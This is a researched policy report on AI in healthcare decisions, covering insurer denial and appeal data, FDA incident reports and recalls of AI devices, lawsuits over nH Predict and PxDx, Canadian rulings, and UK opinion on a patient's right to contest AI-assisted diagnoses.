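Few patients challenge an insurer's refusal to pay, but most of those who do succeed. The FDA's incident reports on AI devices contain little about missed diagnoses, and there seems to be no reported court ruling in Canada, the UK or the US on a misdiagnosis to which AI contributed. None of this is good evidence that such errors are rare, because somebody has to notice an error before it can lead to an appeal, a report or a lawsuit.

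### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The fullest figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a non-profit health research organisation, analysed data that insurers have to send to CMS. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in full or in part, which was 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, at least in part. The other figures in this table follow from those percentages:

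| What happened to the refusals | Number in 2024 | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | About 380,000 | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | About 90,000 | 22 |
| Never appealed | About 3.6 million | 885 |

So about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed. Some patients will have paid for the care themselves, and some doctors will have sent a new request or chosen another treatment, but the data don't show how many.

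Patients appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed refusals, and Kaiser overturned 51.0%. UnitedHealth refused the largest share of requests, 12.8%, but required approval less often than most insurers. KFF found that insurers with fewer requests per member generally refused a larger share of them. An insurer that requires approval only for doubtful treatments would have a high refusal rate even if its decisions were sound.

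The data also don't show which refusals involved AI or what kind of care the patient wanted. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. These figures should show whether insurers refuse MRI scans more often than knee operations, but not whether software recommended the refusal.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

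The 80.7% applies only to refusals that someone appealed, so it does not mean that insurers get 80% of all their refusals wrong. Appealed refusals are unlikely to be typical, because a doctor with little time will probably appeal the cases she expects to win. KFF also points out that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer's first answer could have been reasonable.

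The appeal figures alone barely narrow the possible error rate. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from the 9.3% that insurers overturned on appeal, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if all of those were wrong.

A random sample of all refusals gives a much better estimate of the error rate. In April 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 prior-authorisation refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare doesn't use, and others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

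If the 13% figure also held for 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. Even if all 380,000 successful appeals were among them, about 150,000 wrong refusals would have stood. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and CMS has tightened the rules since 2019, but 13% is still far below 80%.

The same mistake appears in a circulating claim that UnitedHealth uses AI with a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traced the figure to a lawsuit against the company. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If both figures are right, roughly 18 in every 10,000 refusals were successfully appealed. The 9,980 patients who didn't appeal may have had equally good cases, or much worse ones. Potter criticises the insurance industry,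 so his correction is not an attempt to defend UnitedHealth.

### Has automation led to more refusals?

The best-known evidence linking AI to more refusals of care is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for *post-acute care*, which is care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) in the UnitedHealth lawsuit cites the report for the finding that refusals more than doubled after the company began using its naviHealth subsidiary and a tool called nH Predict in 2019.

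This timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase. When UnitedHealthcare gave this work to naviHealth, the staff and procedures changed along with the software, and those changes could also have led to more refusals. The baseline was also unusual because insurers could pause prior authorisation early in the pandemic, according to KFF. A proper comparison would have the same staff handle similar patients' cases with and without nH Predict.

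The Senate staff recommended that CMS make sure predictive software doesn't unduly influence the people who review requests. The experiments on automation bias support that concern.

Simpler automation can also produce wrong refusals. The inspector general separately examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and found that 18% of the refused bills met the rules. Most of these errors came from staff mistakes in manual reviews or from claims systems with incorrect or outdated programming. A programming error is likely to affect many people in the same way.

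### Incident reports on AI devices

The FDA keeps reports from manufacturers, hospitals and the public in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Of those 943 reports, 594 were about two products that don't read scans, a blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes. These products weren't necessarily the least safe. Babic and colleagues note that the makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and that nobody knows how often people used each device.

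The reports fall under 20 FDA product codes, but none are under QDQ, the main code for software that marks suspected cancers on images such as mammograms. Yet at Johns Hopkins alone, AI gave a low score or marked the wrong part of the breast for 15 cancers that doctors found only after a negative mammogram. Hospitals may have had no duty to report such cases, and some mammography products may have reports under other codes. Even so, a regulator that relied on these reports would have very little evidence of how often this software misses cancer.

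The database occasionally includes reports of missed diagnoses. The study found 101 reports under the code for HeartFlow, which uses CT scans to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. One concerned a patient who had a negative result in January 2019 and later developed serious chest pain. Babic and colleagues cite it as a report whose official category doesn't match its description.

The reports are often too incomplete to investigate. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made the report. About 91% were classified as malfunctions, and only two reports were classified as deaths. The descriptions of both deaths indicated that the device had not caused them, so even the most serious category was unreliable.

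*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, describes a different set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. It also concludes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI harms patients. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many patients each device was used on, which MAUDE doesn't record.

#### Recalls

Recalls are a better sign that something was wrong with a product, because a company or regulator has decided to act. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation.

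Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, including the UK. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The makers may have discovered these faults through their own testing, or the researchers may have failed to match some device names. But a hospital that checked for published reports before buying one of these devices could easily have found none.

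Devices with a published clinical study were less likely to face a recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference in recall rates may not be due to the studies themselves. Software sold as part of a machine had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software sold alone. A machine can be recalled for a faulty battery or cable even if its AI works properly. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, the link between missing study information and recalls was uncertain.

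Of the 43 recalled products, 12 had problems with how people used them, the most common type of problem. This fits the FDA's practice of testing how well users work with a device, but it is usually impossible to tell from a recall whether a particular radiologist trusted the device too much.

#### The UK and Canada

The UK and Canada do not seem to have comparable published counts. Ren and colleagues include British safety notices but don't report them separately. The UK commission's proposal for searchable safety information would help if people could search for AI products as a group.

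### Why missed diagnoses seldom become device reports

Hospital staff can see when a scanner stops working and report it, but they may not learn that software missed a cancer. The cancer may come to light a year later at another hospital, whose staff treat the patient and have no reason to ask what software the first hospital used. Even if the first hospital reviews the case, it may blame only the radiologist or decide that a single miss isn't a malfunction.

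The reporting forms don't suit this kind of failure either, because it doesn't fit the usual idea of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues argue that software may perform badly because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data or have changed over time.

Reports can lead to a review of past patients when the fault is easy to trace. In 2016 the MHRA warned that a calculator in SystmOne, a records system used by thousands of English GP practices, could give wrong scores for the risk of heart disease. The supplier could identify patients who might be affected, so GPs could recheck them. The calculator applied a known formula, so the correct score was never in doubt. With mammography software, someone would have to reread the images to find out which low scores were wrong.

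### Do Canadian departments follow the Directive?

There seems to be no published audit of how fully federal departments comply with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. In its reviews of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has mainly considered whether the rules need changing. The reviews don't show, for example, how many refused applicants received the explanation and recourse information that the Directive requires.

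Public lists of software are a rough substitute. In April 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government. Departments had published only 18 algorithmic impact assessments at about that time. But the register included research projects, tools that departments had stopped using and systems that don't contribute to administrative decisions, none of which need an assessment. Some older systems are also exempt, so the difference between the two figures isn't a count of breaches.

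An assessment doesn't prove compliance. A department can state in its questionnaire that an officer makes every final decision, and this may be true even if the officer agrees with the software in seconds. To test the human-involvement rule, an auditor would need to see how long officers spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the software. To test the recourse clause, the auditor could read a sample of refusal letters and count how many people used the recourse routes they describe. Neither check would be especially difficult for a department that keeps good records.

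### Class actions against US insurers

Three large insurers are defending class actions over their use of software to refuse payment. Courts have decided which legal claims can go ahead, but no court has yet found that any of the tools caused a patient to be wrongly denied care.

| Insurer and court | Main allegation | Claims still alive after the 2025 rulings | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, Minnesota | nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement about post-acute care | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Motion to certify the class due 31 December 2026; ready for trial around 6 December 2027 |
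| Humana, Kentucky | Same tool, similar use | Contract, good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud | Motion to certify the class due 15 October 2026 |
| Cigna, California | PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches without opening the files | Some claims of unfair competition and breach of duty to plan members | Class certification brief due 29 October 2026, if the court approved the agreed dates |

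*Certification* is the stage at which a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs can represent everyone in a similar position.

#### UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

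They allege that nH Predict estimated how much care each patient needed by comparing them with similar patients, and that the company made staff follow the tool's estimates or risk dismissal. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days predicted. UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and called that idea a "faulty premise" when it objected to naming the tool's developers. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to name them but left the dispute about how it used the tool for later in the case.

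The company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit because none of the patients had completed the Medicare appeals process. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) agreed that they were required to complete it but excused them from doing so. The patients had alleged that whenever someone won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another refusal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage so that no case could reach a court. The judge, who had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, concluded that such conduct would make finishing the process virtually impossible.

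Medicare Advantage has the strongest appeal rights described in this report, so this allegation matters even to people with no interest in AI. Despite those rights, a patient who wins three appeals in two months and then receives a fourth refusal doesn't know whether she can stay in the nursing home next week.

The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made decisions about their care. A trial would need to settle whether the company kept that promise. Such promises give future patients weak protection because an insurer could reword them. Even then, the federal rule that a health professional must review refusals would still apply.

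The lawsuit has already forced UnitedHealth to disclose information that no individual appeal would have revealed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered it to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what the company's AI review board said about it. The plaintiffs can't get the source code, the underlying data, or documents about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company showed that it didn't use the tool.

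The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) allows a trial no earlier than about four years after the lawsuit began. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had raised this defence only weeks before their expert evidence was due.

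#### Humana

Humana's members make similar allegations about nH Predict. They also allege that staff refused to give patients the tool's reports, so patients could not find out the real reason for a denial.

The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) also let the main claims continue, but for a different reason from the Minnesota court. The Minnesota judge thought the patients were ultimately complaining about refusals of care, while the Kentucky judge decided that the contract claims were about the process. Members had allegedly paid premiums for an individual assessment and got an assessment by AI instead, which could be a breach even if the eventual decision was right. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that claims of fraud and unjust enrichment could also proceed.

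This approach helps patients get into court, but damages for a broken promise about the process would probably be only part of the premium. A woman who paid $60,000 for a nursing home after a refusal might get back a few hundred dollars, the same as a healthy member who never made a claim. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

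#### Cigna

The Cigna lawsuit mostly concerns tests and treatments that patients had already received. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Six people sued over Cigna's use of PxDx, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of them. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal, and there were no such letters for those three. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often hides its use of PxDx but had no evidence to contradict her.

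So half of the people who went to court with experienced lawyers were wrong about whether the software had been used on them. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter mentioning PxDx but says he learned about the practice only from an article by the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna had refused his claim in 2018 and argued that he sued too late. A notice is of little use to patients who can't tell from it that software played a part in the decision.

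Courthouse News reported that the court let some claims continue because Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would judge whether care was necessary. The court dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits. By August 2026 only Rentsch and one other plaintiff remained. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

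### Canadian rulings on software and officials

Canada's closest cases are about immigration and prisons. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian businessman challenged the refusal of his work permit partly because the visa officer had used Chinook, a tool that displays information from applications in a spreadsheet. The Federal Court held that the officer, not the software, had made the decision. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but considered only whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. He upheld the refusal.

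This makes it hard to win just by showing that an official used software. The immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, so a court might look more closely at a program that scores applicants. But under *Haghshenas*, the applicant would still do better to point to a mistake in the reasons, such as an overlooked medical report, than to object to the program.

An applicant has a stronger argument if the software's output is evidence against her. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), a tribunal took away two Somali women's refugee status after the government matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected the government had used Clearview AI's facial-recognition software. The government refused to explain how it made the match, and the tribunal accepted the refusal. The Federal Court set the tribunal's decision aside, in part because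 the women had not had a fair chance to respond. By the same reasoning, someone refused a disability benefit because of an unexplained software score could argue that fairness entitles her to know where the score came from.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the prison service's use of psychological and risk-assessment tests that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken that duty by continuing to use the tests without checking whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, despite knowing of the concern for years.

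The tests in *Ewert* weren't AI, but it is the most promising of these cases for patients because the court didn't accept that a professional's involvement made an unproven tool acceptable. But Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. His case also depended on a duty that applies to federal prisons, so a patient in a provincial hospital would need to rely on a similar duty elsewhere in the law.

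### Why is there no ruling on a missed diagnosis?

No reported judgment in the three countries seems to decide whether a hospital, doctor or software company is liable for a misdiagnosis involving AI. England's health ombudsman doesn't seem to have published a decision on clinical AI either. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed more than 800 US injury cases involving software in 2024 and found few that concerned AI in healthcare, so they drew lessons mostly from older kinds of software.

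*Prismall v Google*, the best-known British lawsuit over hospital software, was about privacy. A patient sued on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose records London's Royal Free hospital trust had shared with Google's DeepMind to develop Streams, an app that alerts staff to kidney injury. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because the patient could not show that every person in such a varied group had a worthwhile case. Patients given wrong results by the same program would differ even more, since each would have to prove their own injury.

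The lack of rulings is partly due to the years that can pass between an error and a judgment. A woman whose cancer was missed in 2023 might learn of it in 2024, sue in 2026 and wait until 2028 or later for a judgment. But the FDA has been authorising AI to read scans for many years, so if patients were regularly suing, some cases should have reached court by now.

It probably matters more that the patient doesn't need to mention the software. If a radiologist missed a visible tumour, suing over her reading is simpler and cheaper than investigating a program whose maker will hire its own experts. The patient may not even know that a program was used. Court records could therefore already include misdiagnoses that AI contributed to but that are described as ordinary mistakes by a radiologist.

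Most successful negligence claims also settle, often on confidential terms. Settling can be good for the patient, who gets compensation sooner and avoids the risk of a trial. But it leaves no judgment for later patients to rely on, and it may prevent them from learning that the same software was involved in an earlier case.

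## What patients and clinicians say, and the case for a right to contest

People in the UK generally want to know when AI is part of their care and want a clinician to stay in charge. Clinicians mostly agree that they should, but worry about being blamed for the software's mistakes. These preferences don't determine what hospitals owe patients, and scholars disagree about whether patients should have a right to contest an AI-assisted diagnosis. The case is strong for a right to information and a fresh reading, and weaker for a formal appeal.

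### What the UK public wants

The National Commission gathered views in several ways before it made its recommendations, and the MHRA published a summary in June 2026. The main exercises differed in size and in how people came to take part:

| Research | Who took part | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation survey, July to October 2025 | 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff | Online panel, weighted to match the census |
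| Ipsos survey, December 2025 | 2,214 UK adults | Panel recruited from random addresses |
| Call for evidence, December 2025 to February 2026 | 761 people and organisations | Anyone could respond |
| Professional discussions, February and March 2026 | 117 people from 31 organisations | Through healthcare providers and professional networks |
| Focus groups, March 2026 | 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability | Through voluntary organisations |
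| Public workshops, March and April 2026 | 75 members of the public | In three places in England and Wales |

Only the two surveys can show roughly what the whole population thinks. In the Ipsos survey, people accepted AI most readily for administrative tasks and least readily for deciding which patients to treat first. Every use became less acceptable without human oversight, especially the riskier clinical ones. The Health Foundation's survey found a similar pattern and a strong preference for being told about AI, particularly when the risk is higher. The MHRA's summary gives no percentages for these findings, so it is hard to tell how large the majorities were.

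Many people in the Ipsos survey thought AI should be at least as safe as the best health professionals, which is a stricter test than the one the MHRA favours, where AI is compared with what clinicians actually achieve. A minority thought AI would never be safe enough.

These answers come from people with little experience of the subject. More than a quarter of the Ipsos sample didn't know where the NHS uses AI. Most of the 32 earlier UK studies that the Health Foundation reviewed asked about hypothetical situations.

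The focus groups were too small to generalize from, but they let participants explain what they meant. Participants wanted plain-language information, a person to talk to and a way to opt out. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the software worked.

### The call for evidence

The call for evidence is the source of a widely reported figure. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. They were answering a question about safety and performance standards, not about the framework as a whole. Other questions covered transparency, liability and the framework's effect on innovation, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) breaks the answers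 down by group:

| Group | Framework is not sufficient on transparency | Liability law is unfit for AI | Framework is "somewhat loose" or "too loose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 83% | 75% | 77% |
| Health professionals | 66% | 50% | 52% |
| Healthcare providers | 64% | 49% | 38% |
| Industry | 54% | At most 24% | At most 35% |

Respondents chose to take part, and people who have had a bad experience or who sell AI products have more reason than most to fill in a long government questionnaire. About a third of the responses came from patients and the public, according to the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), and the 83% describes those volunteers, not British patients in general.

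The wording of the questions matters too. The last column comes from a question about innovation, but its answer options ran from "stifles innovation" to "risks patient safety", so someone who thought the rules both blocked good products and let bad ones through had no suitable option. No question covered whether a patient should be able to challenge a diagnosis or insist on a human review.

Respondents raised some of these matters anyway in their written answers. Patients and members of the public expected a clinician to check any clinical decision that involved AI, and industry respondents also supported a human in the loop. Patients wanted more information when something went wrong. Health professionals agreed that patients should know about AI but wanted explanations to be proportionate.

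The answers on complaints showed that some health professionals didn't know the Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices. Others said that staff under pressure report too few incidents of any kind. A better reporting form won't help much if staff don't know about it or are too busy to use it.

The question on liability gave two scenarios: a professional overrides a correct AI result, or follows an incorrect one. Respondents disagreed about whether the professional, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable, and many wanted liability shared among them. Nearly everyone wanted more clarity, but that is not much of a consensus, because a clear rule could make any of them liable.

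### What clinicians say

The clinicians and organisations in the professional discussions wanted AI to support their judgement, not replace it. They expected to remain accountable for decisions but were unsure who would be legally liable if the software misled them. They also said junior staff may not feel able to question an AI result if their hospital's culture discourages it. This could weaken human review even where the rules give clinicians full power to override the software.

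At a separate meeting, lawyers, regulators and organisations that defend doctors thought patients might not know that AI had influenced their care and would struggle to prove that it had harmed them. At another meeting, eight companies said they would rather have clearer guidance on liability than new legislation.

Older American surveys suggest similar caution. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Yet 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, so the answer depends a lot on how the question describes the technology. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, 66% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, and 47% chose more oversight as the regulatory step that would most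 increase their trust in AI. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving subject, and neither covers Canada.

### Ploug and Holm's case for patients

Ploug and Holm derive the four parts of their right to contest from interests that patients have whether or not a computer is involved:

| What the patient can contest | Why | What the woman with the missed cancer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Privacy, and protection from harm if her records are wrong or out of date | Which of my images and records did the software use? |
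| Bias | Protection from discrimination | Who labelled the training images, and did anyone test the software for bias? |
| Performance | Protection from harm | How often does it miss cancers, and what would make you reconsider my result? |
| Division of labour | Protection from harm if staff rely too much on the software | What did the software decide, and what did the radiologist decide? |

If she could show that bias was a realistic possibility, she could also ask for an investigation of her own case. The hospital might, for example, rerun the software with some of her data changed to see whether the result changed.

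This right doesn't require explaining every calculation inside the software, so it wouldn't stop hospitals from using complex models. Hospitals and developers would still have to pay to collect the information and train staff to explain it. Ploug and Holm add that patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis, since a doctor can also be biased or mistaken and can't fully reconstruct her own reasoning.

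Explainable software would not be enough to answer patients' questions. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients might reasonably ask, such as why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. The usual technical methods show which features of the data, or which part of an image, influenced the software's output. They don't explain what the doctor was thinking or why she rejected another diagnosis.

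Ploug and Holm think patients ask for explanations because they want to be more certain, because the result surprised them, or because they suspect something is wrong. A good explanation may satisfy the first two groups, but those who suspect a problem may need a way to contest the result.

A woman with a clear mammogram has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the hospital's duty to tell her about the AI is important. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that patients rarely learn when AI has contributed to a finding, and argues that those who do are better able to seek a second opinion and report errors.

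Hospitals could instead ask for consent before using AI, or let patients refuse it. But Ploug and Holm argued in their 2023 paper on second opinions that a patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but also loses its benefits. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that refusing is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative, and that "consent is not contestability". A woman who agreed to AI screening last year may still want someone to look at her images again.

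### Kaminski and Urban's case from due process

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) start from due process, the legal principle that people should get a fair procedure when an authority makes a decision that seriously affects them. Most American proposals for regulating AI relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems. Kaminski and Urban also want individuals to have a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. Covering private companies would matter in American health care, because the constitutional right to due process generally binds only government.

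They look for models in systems that already handle huge numbers of disputes, including the US rules on credit card bills. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days is entitled to an investigation without needing a lawyer, and the card company must finish it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. A hospital could handle requests for a fresh reading in much the same way, though it would need to be faster.

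Few patients can check their own mammograms the way a cardholder can check a bill against what she bought. A right to contest a diagnosis therefore depends far more on information and on access to an expert than a right to contest a charge does.

Kaminski and Urban also distinguish rights to a procedure from rules about who should win. The UK's Article 22C gives patients a procedure but doesn't specify when the hospital must change its decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making* finds a similar weakness in EU law, which lets patients express their views but doesn't require anyone to act on them. A stronger medical rule might require further tests whenever a qualified reviewer sees something suspicious.

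### Can a patient appeal a fact about her body?

If an official refuses a pension by misapplying the rules, an appeal can correct the decision, but no appeal can change whether a patient has a tumour. On this view, a patient who doubts her diagnosis needs a better test rather than a hearing. Ploug and Holm accept part of this. They think the right to contest could reasonably be stronger in law and finance than in health care, because health care is supposed to serve the patient's interests, while courts and lenders also have to weigh other people's.

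This is a good argument against medical tribunals, but not against letting patients contest a diagnosis. A diagnosis is a judgement based on evidence, and the patient may have evidence that nobody has considered, such as a new lump. The diagnosis can also determine what care she gets, as when an insurer refuses an MRI because her mammogram was clear. She needs a qualified person to reconsider the evidence quickly, which a legal panel is unlikely to do.

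Ploug and Holm argue that patients need a new right because their existing freedom to seek a second opinion is not enough. They say the health system should have a duty to provide second opinions. Otherwise, patients who can pay may get one much more easily than those who can't. Second opinions are also currently practical only when treatment isn't urgent, but clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software when they are short of time.

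Their argument for giving this right specifically to patients diagnosed with AI is less convincing. They say that a doctor who looks at a scan again may notice her mistake, whereas unchanged software will repeat its wrong answer. That is true of autonomous diagnosis, but in the missed-cancer case a radiologist also read the images and could look again. If two radiologists working without software miss a woman's cancer, she seems to have just as good a claim to a fresh reading. Giving the right to all patients would also spare them from having to prove that the hospital used AI.

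### Would individual reviews be worth the cost?

Suppose a faulty update makes mammography software miss 50 visible tumours at one hospital, and radiologists miss them too. If a tenth of these women ask for a fresh reading, close to the share of refusals that people appeal in Medicare Advantage, at most 5 of the 50 get the right answer. Those who ask are also unlikely to be typical. In the Ipsos survey, graduates knew more about where the NHS uses AI, so they may be quicker to question it.

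Individual challenges are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring the software, which is why Kaminski and Urban want both. A challenge can still help other patients if the hospital, after confirming a mistake, checks other scans that the same version processed.

Reviews also take up clinicians' time, but telling patients about AI could take more. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a 60- to 90-second disclosure with a short fact label, a check that the patient has understood and the option of human-only review. For 10,000 screening patients, that would take 167 to 250 hours. If 1% of them later asked for a fresh reading and each took five minutes, the readings would take about 8 hours. The 1% and the five minutes are guesses, and difficult cases would take longer.

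Much of the information that Ploug and Holm require, such as the software's accuracy and training data, is the same for every patient, so the manufacturer could write it once. This is another reason to put the notice in the result letter and save conversations for patients who want them.

### What if the human reviewer is worse?

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises a more serious objection, that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to cause more mistakes. If so, a right to human review could harm the people it is meant to protect. They might do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine, whose risk estimates match patients' actual outcomes.

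*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if some theories predict that they would be better off. But that chapter is about automated legal decisions. In medicine, a patient who insists on a human may get a worse diagnosis, when an accurate diagnosis is what she came for.

Whether a review helps depends largely on who asks for it and what the reviewer can do. In experiments, clinicians corrected some AI errors but also rejected some correct results. A woman who asks for a review because she has found a lump gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have. The hospital can also limit the harm from a bad review. A reviewer who sees something suspicious on a scan that the software cleared can order another test, and the main risk is that the test is unnecessary. If the software marked a suspicious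 area and the reviewer disagrees, the hospital should be much slower to cancel the follow-up.

Ploug and Holm would also give patients the opposite right, to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to be more accurate than one involving a human. Ploug argues in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* that patients weigh accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care differently. Some would accept a slightly less accurate result from a person they can question, and others would choose the software. To choose sensibly, they would need to know how accurate each option is for people like them.
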